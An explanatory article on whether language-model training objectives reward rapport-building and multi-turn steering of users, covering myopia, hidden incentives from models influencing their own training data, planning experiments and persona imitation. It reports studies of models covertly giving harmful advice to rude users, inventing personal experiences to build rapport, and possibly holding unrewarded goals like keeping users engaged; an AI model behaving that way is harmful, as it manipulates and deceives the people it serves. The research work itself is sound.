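# Training Incentives for Rapport and Long-Horizon Dialogue Strategy in Language Models

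## What a training objective can reward in a conversation

Language models are computer programs that take in text and assign a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer people instead of just continuing a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score. The training objective is the rule for computing that score.

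People talk to language models for many turns, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model, and they often come back another day. A human adviser in that position has reasons to think beyond the current exchange, because trust takes time to build and a tedious question now may save trouble later. Whether training gives a model any comparable reason depends on what the objective scores. Most models are trained on several objectives in sequence, and these can differ in whether they provide such a reason.

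As a running example, suppose a user opens a chat after a week away and the model's reply begins, "I'm glad you came back." Each training method below could produce that sentence in a different way.

### The training methods

Pretraining, the first stage, uses next-token prediction. Developers feed the model existing text, mostly from the web, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss (a score that training pushes down) is

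$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives high probability to what people actually wrote. If characters in novels and members of online forums tend to greet a returning friend with "I'm glad you came back", predicting those words in those places lowers the loss.

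The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning on example dialogues trains the model to answer instead. Developers collect conversations with good replies, written by people or by other models, add markers that show who is speaking, and continue training with the same loss. They usually mask the user's messages, so the model processes them as context but is not scored on predicting them. In conversations with several turns, developers may score every assistant reply or only the last one. Either way, the user's messages are already in the transcript and do not depend on what the model would have said.

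Fine-tuning of this kind needs somebody to supply the good reply. Judging replies is easier than writing them, and preference training builds on that. An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which gives any reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x, y)$. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a judge prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ at

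$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers either one is one half. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 0.73, and a lead of two points raises it to 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If annotators like warm openings, "I'm glad you came back" will raise a reply's score, whether or not any user comes back.

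Annotators can also compare replies many turns into a conversation. When they do so at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose. Lambert explains that developers can later split the conversation into separate training examples, each with the preceding turns as its prompt.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that earn a high reward. Its vocabulary comes from problems such as games and robot control. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and here the language model is the policy. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, often with later rewards counting for less:

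$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. An action that earns little immediately can still be the best one if it leads to large rewards later, which is why reinforcement learning matters for long conversations.

When reinforcement learning is applied to language models, however, an episode usually ends after one reply. Developers draw a prompt from a dataset, the model writes a reply, and the reward model scores it. The reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit. Developers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point, which limits how much training can change the model to increase the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives much the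 same outline for ChatGPT: developers start with a pre-trained base model, fine-tune it on ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt and several reward signals rate the answer.

The mathematics also allows longer episodes. Lambert notes that developers can treat a conversation of many turns as one episode, in which case the reply helps determine the input the model receives next. Training recipes in 2026 also contain more stages than the outline above, including a growing amount of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. One can still examine each stage's objective separately.

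### Rapport and dialogue strategy

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, proposed that rapport has three components: mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination, the sense that two people are in step. One component can be present without another. Old friends in a heated argument, for example, may be well coordinated without being warm. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the importance of each component changes over time. New acquaintances look mainly for warmth and attention and forgive some awkwardness, while people who know each other well expect the conversation to run smoothly and need less politeness.

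Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal define rapport as something that exists only between people, not as a trait of either one. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether the model has anything that would make rapport mutual. Here, rapport means only the user's trust in, liking for and ease with the model, carried from one turn or session to the next. The psychological account allows for this one-sided case, since a person can display interest and warmth without feeling them, and the other person may still feel rapport.

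In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard treat a relationship as something persistent that two parties build over a series of interactions, and they call computer systems designed to do this with their users "relational agents". They also report a distinction from customer service research between a service relationship, in which the customer expects to meet the same provider again, and a "pseudorelationship", in which the customer expects the same firm but a different person. Someone who returns to a chat assistant could be in either position, because the developer may have replaced the model since the last visit while keeping the name on the screen.

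Rapport also differs from engagement, which concerns how much a person takes part. *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (2025) treats them as separate aspects of a dialogue system's quality and associates rapport with connection, respect and mutual trust. The amount of time a person spends with a system may not reflect how much they trust it.

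Dialogue strategy means choosing a reply for its effect on later turns as well as its immediate merit. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, studied this trade-off in ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS could let callers say what they wanted, or lead them through narrow questions one at a time, such as whether to select messages by sender or by subject, and then which sender. In the sample dialogues, a caller needs four utterances to reach a particular message when ELVIS leads and two when the caller does. Being led is tedious, but it keeps callers to words the speech recogniser is likely to understand. Which approach is better depends on how the rest of the call goes, so Walker calculated the value of each point in a dialogue from the values of the points that could follow it, working back from the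 end of the call.

*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each conversation as an episode with a single return at its end. In one of its tasks, the model asks a simulated user to donate to charity. The return is 1 if the user has made a voluntary commitment that still stands when the dialogue finishes, and 0 otherwise. A friendly remark in the second turn has no reward of its own and can raise the return only by making that commitment more likely. Training therefore also has to determine how much each turn contributed, a problem known as credit assignment.

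Rapport and strategy need not go together. A buyer who opens with a low price to leave room for later concessions is acting strategically, even if they build no rapport. A model may also build a lot of rapport without any strategy, simply because it has picked up a pleasant manner.

### How far ahead a score reaches

The horizon of an objective is how far ahead the consequences that affect its score can lie. Four horizons matter for conversation.

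| Horizon | What the objective scores | When "I'm glad you came back" scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Each next token of an existing text | The text has those words at that point |
| Reply | One whole reply to a fixed conversation so far | The rater or reward model prefers a reply with that opening |
| Conversation | The reply together with the turns that follow it | The rest of the chat goes better because of it |
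| Many sessions | What happens across separate visits | The user returns again, or later visits go better |

Rewarding whole replies instead of individual tokens already encourages some looking ahead, because training can reinforce an opening sentence that leads to a better ending. This effect stops at the reply's final token.

It is easy to mistake a long memory for a long horizon. A model may read fifty earlier turns before it answers and still receive a score for that one answer only. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on conversations of many turns, draw the line by asking where the next user message comes from. In a static setting the history and the target reply are fixed in advance. In an interactive one, the next input $q_{t+1}$ depends on the history $h_t$ and on the reply $r_t$ that the model has just given:

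$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

A clarifying question, for instance, may bring out a requirement the user had not mentioned. Li and colleagues use the distinction to sort tests of finished models, but it applies equally to training. A dataset of fixed transcripts is static, however many turns the conversations contain.

One session can affect another only if something persists between them, such as the user's memory or a record kept by software. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people who talked with a model every day. Each night, one version of the system wrote a running summary of all earlier sessions and placed it in the model's instructions for the next session. With this summary, what the model says on Monday can change the conversation on Tuesday. The summary does not extend the horizon of the model's training objective, because the developer did not add a reward for how Tuesday's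 conversation goes.

### Incentive, disposition and the ability to plan

Discussions of friendly chatbots often confuse incentives, dispositions and the ability to plan. A training objective gives an incentive for a behaviour if showing more of that behaviour would improve the training score. A disposition is what a trained model tends to do, whether or not its objective rewarded it. A model has the ability to plan if it can work out where a reply may lead several turns later and choose its reply accordingly.

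A model may write "I'm glad you came back" for any of three reasons. It may be copying text, because people in its training data greeted each other that way. It may be writing what raters prefer, because replies with warm openings won more comparisons. Or it may be trying to secure another visit, because an earlier objective rewarded visits and the greeting helped bring them about. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so a transcript alone cannot show which reason applies.

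In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formally define the kind of incentive involved in securing another visit. Their causal diagram has a decision $D$, a utility $U$ that the system should maximise, and another variable $X$. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on $X$ would by itself change expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can gain by changing opinions. The diagram has the same shape when replies replace posts, rapport replaces opinions, and return visits replace clicks.

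This definition excludes side effects. If every optimal policy happens to make users fonder of the system, but their fondness has no path back to the utility, Everitt and colleagues would say that there is no control incentive on fondness. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "incentive" less strictly, defining it by what the best policy would in fact do to people, as judged from outside the training set-up. The paper considers an objective that rewards only randomness in a system's actions. Under the older, stricter usage, any influence on people in that example would be an accidental side effect. The stricter sense is more useful for rapport because it separates a reward for friendly wording from a reward for what friendliness later gets the user to do.

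In the strict sense, an incentive is a fact about optimal policies, and real training may stop far short of an optimum. The reward may be too noisy to learn from, or the penalty for drifting from the starting model may outweigh the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns its reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns what optimal policies would gain. Evidence about an objective therefore cannot replace evidence about the model trained on it.

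Planning ability may also come from pretraining. The text used there contains many salespeople, therapists and diplomats who think several moves ahead, and predicting what they say may require some grasp of how they plan. Lambert describes later training as largely drawing out abilities that the base model already has, but adds that this description fits light fine-tuning better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind the newest models. A model can also have an ability that it doesn't use until prompted. If a company instructs its chatbot to win back customers who have stopped visiting, the chatbot may act quite strategically because of that instruction, even if no training objective ever rewarded a return visit.

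### A test for each objective

A training objective can reward steering a user if and only if a reply could change the training score solely by changing what the user does later.

One test of a training objective compares two ways a conversation could continue after the same reply, with any rating of the reply's wording held fixed. In one, the user relaxes, explains the real problem and returns another day. In the other, the user closes the window and never returns. If the score used to update the model's parameters must be the same in both cases, the objective is consequence-blind and gives no incentive to bring about the first continuation, though it may still reward wording such as "I'm glad you came back". If the score can differ, the reply can affect it by influencing what the user does.

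An annotator may prefer a reply because it seems likely to keep a user's trust. The score then reflects a guess about the future, but the user's actual behaviour has no effect on it. A model trained on such scores has an incentive to write what annotators believe will build trust, whether or not it does.

A "yes" also doesn't show the direction of the incentive. A company that wants to save on computing might give higher scores to short conversations. The user's next action would then greatly affect the score, and the highest-scoring reply might be a brisk one that sends the user away. A path doesn't show how strong an incentive is either, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The diagram is the same whether a return visit adds a thousandth of a point to the score or determines all of it.

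## Whether next-token prediction rewards steering a conversation

People often call next-token prediction short-sighted, or "myopic", because each term of its loss concerns a single token. The word has several meanings. A post on an AI safety forum by the pseudonymous writer janus (2023), *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, separates three of them:

- Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all.
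- Value myopia means giving no weight to accuracy on any token after the next one.
- Consequence-blindness means choosing an output without regard to what that output will cause.

Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind, but it does not produce either of the other two kinds of myopia. Cognitive myopia is the easier one to rule out, because the loss rewards thinking about the future when doing so improves the prediction of the present token. For example, a model can better predict a strong player's next move in the record of a chess game if it works out how the opponent would respond.

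### Preparation for later tokens

Most language models are transformers, and value myopia fails because of how transformers work. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it through a stack of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the hidden states at earlier positions. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is quite likely to be "is", and the tower's location doesn't help predict it. According to janus, interpretability experiments show that models look up such facts as soon as the noun appears, and later positions then use them.

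Training produces this behaviour through the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to lower the loss. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, break the gradient down by position. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's parameters as used at position $i$. All positions share the same parameters, so the total gradient is

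$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to reduce the loss at later positions, which it affects through attention. Training may therefore make a model with limited capacity slightly less accurate on one token in exchange for a larger gain on a later one.

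Hidden states could also help later predictions by coincidence. Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" to mean computing something that the current token doesn't need because a later one will. They use "breadcrumbs" to mean that the features that best serve the current token also happen to be useful later. To tell the two apart, they trained some models with the $j > i$ terms removed. These models could still read their earlier hidden states, but training never shaped those states for later use.

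The first test was an artificial task designed to require pre-caching. A two-layer model had to output, at random positions, the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten inputs, which is much easier if it computes each sine when the input arrives. In one version of the task, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached only 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

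Ordinary language needed far less preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of having context, so breadcrumbs explain most of what this small model does.

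When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the two kinds of training widened with size from 70 million parameters upward. They fine-tuned existing checkpoints instead of training from scratch, so part of the gap may come from losing pre-caching that the models had already learned. Janus describes informal experiments on models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters in which the performance loss also grew with size, but gives no figures. Wu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about preparation across several turns, because their 64-token passages are shorter than many single chat replies.

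Pre-caching also differs from steering because it changes the model's hidden states to prepare for later text but does not affect what that text is.

### Why steering earns nothing on fixed text

Suppose a chat log in the training data contains a curt reply followed by an irritated message from the user. A model might give a high probability to a warm reply at that point, but the log still has the curt one. When the model goes on to predict the user's message, it receives the curt reply as context. Researchers call this practice of supplying the true preceding tokens "teacher forcing". The argument that pretraining gives no reward for steering has four steps:

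1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the training text.
2. That text already exists, and the model always receives the true earlier tokens, whatever it predicted.
3. A prediction therefore cannot change which tokens come later or the context in which the model must predict them.
4. So the model cannot lower its loss by making the rest of the conversation friendlier, longer or easier to predict.

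Next-token prediction trains a model on fixed text, so the model's output cannot change the user's next message. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this means no arrow runs from the output to that message, and the model therefore has no control incentive on it. The same is true of fine-tuning on example dialogues, because those transcripts are also fixed.

In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld uses a toy model to show how training can reward preparation without rewarding steering. One component summarises an input $x$. A second uses the summary to predict $z_1$, and a third uses the summary and the true $z_1$ to predict $z_2$. Because both predictions depend on the summary, training may shape it to improve the prediction of $z_2$ even if this makes the prediction of $z_1$ somewhat worse. But training would not reward predicting $z_1 = 0$ more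 often to make the next step easier, even if $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0 and hard to predict otherwise. The third component receives the true $z_1$, so this would make the prediction of $z_1$ worse without helping to predict $z_2$.

Suppose 60% of the replies in a dataset are curt and 40% are warm, and each reply is treated as a single choice between the two. A model's loss on a prediction, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what actually happened, so the loss is 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of one half. The loss on the user's next line is 2 bits after a curt reply and 0.5 bits after a warm one, perhaps because contented users mostly say thank you.

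A model that matches the data pays, on average,

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

for the reply. A model that gives a warm reply a probability of 90% pays

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 2.05 \text{ bits}$$

Neither model changes the user's lines. Of these, 60% still follow curt replies and 40% follow warm ones, so their average loss is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.4$ bits for both models.

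| Average cost in bits | Model matches the data (40% warm) | Model shifts to 90% warm |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.97 | 2.05 |
| User's next line | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Total | 2.37 | 3.45 |

Raising the share of warm replies from 40% to 90% adds 1.08 bits to the model's loss on replies and doesn't reduce its loss on user lines, because those lines respond to the replies in the data. If users responded to the model's own replies instead, their lines would add only 0.65 bits on average at 90% warmth. An objective that included this reduction and still penalized the model for departing from the data would reach its minimum at about 64% warm replies instead of 40%. The incentive to steer therefore appears as soon as the score depends on how users respond to the model's own output.

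### Training on text the model helped to write

The argument's weakest premise is that the training text does not depend on the model. The web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and developers can also train a model on its own conversations with users. janus accepts that consequence-blindness partly fails to hold in these cases, and considers the effect on training unclear.

Training on model-written text does not by itself restore the reward for steering, because the conversations are already fixed when training starts, just as human-written text is. In the example above, the model gives warm replies 40% of the time, so retraining it on an unfiltered sample of its conversations teaches it to be warm 40% of the time again, apart from chance variation. A warmer model would produce conversations that are easier to predict in the next round, but no step of the training compares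 those conversations with the ones the current model produces.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of loop, in which a learner's outputs change its future inputs. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learning algorithm would not learn the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. Repeated retraining on a model's own conversations can thus create an incentive to steer them that stays hidden under ordinary training.

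Researchers built small "unit tests" to find out which algorithms reveal an incentive to make later predictions easier. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes a later prediction easier. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never did it.

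Adding an outer selection loop, population-based training, often made large populations of learners fail the test, even though each learner still used the same short-sighted loss. In this method, many learners train in parallel, and the system periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The selection step compares learners partly on performance that their own earlier predictions had made easier to achieve.

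The incentive can also be revealed without an outer loop. In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, where cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it should ignore the later point and never cooperate. Yet in three of five runs, a standard algorithm called Q-learning settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the point for having cooperated the step before, and the algorithm credited that point to the current action.

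Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each action. In the unit tests, it mostly reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training. It did not work well in their news recommender simulation, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but caused larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service.

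A chat developer could create such an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it releases two versions of a model, measures how well each predicts its own conversations, and keeps the better one. With the numbers used earlier, a version that is warm 40% of the time would have an average loss of 2.37 bits per exchange, compared with 1.12 for a version that is warm 90% of the time. The warmer version's loss is lower because both its own replies and its users' lines are more predictable. The developer would therefore be selecting for warmth that makes users predictable, even though each version was trained only to predict accurately. Testing both versions on the same fixed text would remove this advantage.

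The unit tests are harder to apply to a finished language model. Krueger and colleagues designed them for learning algorithms, which have a reward to pursue, whereas a pretrained model first has to be given a goal. A prompt could describe a goal, but the result might depend on the wording. Researchers could instead fine-tune the model on the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding it only for the current step, and see whether it cooperates anyway. Even so, a model that cooperated might be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. Running the test in an invented language could make imitation less likely, though a capable model might still recognise a published test.

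### Learning to plan from fixed text

Teacher forcing rules out steering, and it can also make it harder for a model to learn to plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a simple path-finding task. Each graph has a central node with $d$ separate paths leading out of it. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the central node as its start, and the end of one path as its goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to know which of the $d$ paths ends at the goal. The task would be easy if the model worked backwards from the goal, since only one node leads to each node along the way.

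Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about one time in $d$, the same rate as guessing among the $d$ possible first steps.

The models failed because teacher forcing gave them a shortcut. When a model learns to predict the fourth node of a path, it is given the correct third node, so it can look up the connection and copy the next node from the list without using any information about where the path ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first node still requires it to look ahead, and that one token is not enough for it to learn the whole search.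 To check this, they gave the trained models a random first step. The models followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with many paths, where training itself was difficult.

They also tried two changes to the training. One hid the correct path from the model's input, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. The other trained the model to output the path in reverse order, and then even models trained from scratch could solve the task. Both changes made planning easier to learn, but the objective was still consequence-blind, because the correct path was fixed and the models had no reason to influence what came next.

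This was an artificial task, and Bachmann and Nagarajan only conjecture that story-writing suffers in the same way. Models do learn some planning from ordinary text. Much of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets, where a writer may need to choose the last word early. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this planning with improvisation, in which the model writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyming word only at the end.

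*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before it began the second line, the model already had an internal representation of the word "rabbit", and it went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

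Haiku had been trained further after pretraining, so this finding alone does not show what next-token prediction can teach. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base and instruction-tuned models. They changed the hidden state at the end of a couplet's first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one.

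Maar and colleagues tested whether models write the middle of the second line to fit its ending. They deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Planning was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, but base models showed it too. Next-token prediction is therefore enough to teach some planning within a line.

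In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion by setting a stricter standard for planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first. Models with 14 billion parameters or more did this reliably, and suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely.

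Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. They could redirect the rhyme in the larger models about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had. This partly conflicts with the results of Maar and colleagues, who changed the hidden states differently and used a different test of whether the earlier words fit.

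A model may also hold information about a coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the rhyme from a model's hidden state at the line break, and these worked well on the larger models in three families. Replacing that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the output of only one model, Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept using the last word of the first line, so they may just refer back to it when producing the rhyme.

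The models in these experiments planned over short distances. The rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary prose, their classifiers predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Larger models may well plan further, since planning increased with size in all three studies. Models that write out their reasoning before they reply can also plan in words, so they don't have to hold the whole plan in their hidden states.

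### Why planning ability is not a motive

Training rewarded the model for planning rhymes because the poets in its data had planned theirs, and it would have rewarded a clumsy rhyme just as much wherever a poet had written one. The ability to plan a rhyme therefore doesn't, by itself, give a model a reason to seek a particular response from the reader.

The same holds when the training text contains people who are trying to influence each other. In a sales transcript, for instance, the loss depends on how well the model predicts the salesperson's words, not on whether the sale succeeds. If the salesperson says something tactless and loses the customer, the model scores best by predicting the tactless remark. A model trained this way can still act strategically in a live chat by imitating someone who is trying to influence others, but the strategy then comes from the character it is imitating.

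A more difficult objection is that a model may develop goals that its training never rewarded. Training tests the model's predictions but does not directly check what produces them. A model could in principle acquire a goal such as keeping users talking and still predict fixed text accurately. The loss would not reinforce that goal, but it would not remove it either as long as the predictions stayed good. janus accepts this possibility but thinks prediction is more likely than other kinds of training to produce a model whose goals match its training objective.

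A live chat is also where such a goal would first have an effect, because the model's words there change what the user writes next. janus reports that larger models often seem to notice that they are generating text instead of predicting text that already exists. One commenter doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

This objection is about the dispositions a model might acquire, so it doesn't undermine the argument about the objective. The planning experiments can't settle the objection, because they test for representations of particular words, and a goal concerning the user might not correspond to any one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that finding a hidden goal would require starting from a broader action, such as making a certain suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the model. They add that little research has tried this yet.

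## Friendly behaviour learned by imitation

A model can learn to befriend, comfort and persuade people by predicting training text in which people do this to one another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes this learning in terms of personas, where a persona is the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because persona and situation together predict what they will do.

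Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is mainly talking to a character. A simplified way to write the idea is

$$P(\text{reply} \mid h) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid h)\, P(\text{reply} \mid c, h)$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far and $c$ runs over the characters who might be speaking. Suppose the model gives 30% probability to a warm friend and 70% to a formal clerk. The friend would open with "I'm glad you came back" 20% of the time and the clerk 1% of the time. If that sentence appears, the probability of the friend rises to $0.06 / 0.067$, or about 90%, so the next reply will probably be warm too. Nothing in the calculation refers to what the user will do next.

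Persuasion over several turns can arise in the same way. A model that accurately predicts a charity fundraiser's messages will first ask about a person's family and then, if the person hesitates to donate, mention their children. As with the salesperson in a sales transcript, the strategy belongs to the character. A training objective that ignores the consequences of the model's outputs is enough to teach it.

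### Evidence that imitation is enough

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 11,000 everyday dialogues, solely to make each speaker's real next line more probable. In one version, the model wrote out some reasoning first, and training reinforced reasoning that helped the prediction. When a speaker said that their cat had run away, this version replied, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." People often build rapport by mentioning a similar experience, and the model did so by making one up. Two annotators compared 100 of its replies with the real ones and preferred the model's about half the time.

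Gandhi and colleagues tried a different reward, in which a judge model scored how well each reply matched the real reply in meaning and information. This produced long replies full of needless affirmations, and the annotators never preferred them. Simple imitation kept the model's friendliness closer to what people write.

Models also imitate the way people adapt to each other's way of speaking. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared the models' lines with the human lines they replaced. In 79% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of their partner's words than the human speaker had, and in 62.5% they matched the length of the partner's message more closely. Pretrained models generally mirrored their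 partners more than instruction-tuned ones did, so mirroring doesn't depend on a reward for pleasing people. Blevins and colleagues suspect that its causes in models are very different from those in people.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about behaviour over several turns. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly. Each training example was a request for a story followed by the whole story, so the data contained no chats in which an assistant behaved this way.

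The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations with a simulated user, on topics the stories did not cover. The model never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations in which the user became insulting midway. The rate in those conversations was 0.9% for a model fine-tuned only on harmless stories. The model had learned to retaliate covertly against rudeness, although no reward depended on how a user reacted.

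Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows that such habits are tied to particular characters. When told not to do something, helpful characters in the stories started talking about bees, and dismissive characters talked about crows. (Other runs swapped the animals.) After fine-tuning, another model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed.

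### What ordinary assistants do

Commercial assistants are trained by more than imitation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. But Claude models also express distress and joy, according to Marks and colleagues, who say they know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward this. Surveys of finished assistants therefore show their dispositions but not which stage of training produced them.

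Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a test called AnthroBench that looks for 14 behaviours likely to make a model seem human. They fall into four groups:

- claims to be a person, such as having a childhood or a family, and the use of words like "I"
- claims to have desires, emotions or agency
- claims to have a body, to move or to sense things
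- relationship-building, which covers empathy, validation, relating to the user's experiences and explicit talk of a friendship or romance

Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated a user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants: Mistral Large, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Three models judged the replies, including the tested version of Claude. All four assistants showed a similar mix of human-like behaviours, and relationship-building was the most common category. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. The figures for empathy are rough, because human raters agreed only about 56% of the time on whether a message showed it.

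For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns 2 to 5, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed them. This doesn't show that the models gradually warmed to the user, because even a behaviour with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each turn would first appear after the opening turn in about 76% of the conversations that contained it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that when one reply showed human-like behaviour, the next was more likely to show it too. Imitation would produce this pattern, since one warm reply is evidence that the speaker is a warm character. The topic could also produce it, because a conversation about loneliness invites empathy at every turn. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing only one reply mid-conversation and comparing what the model writes next with and without the change.

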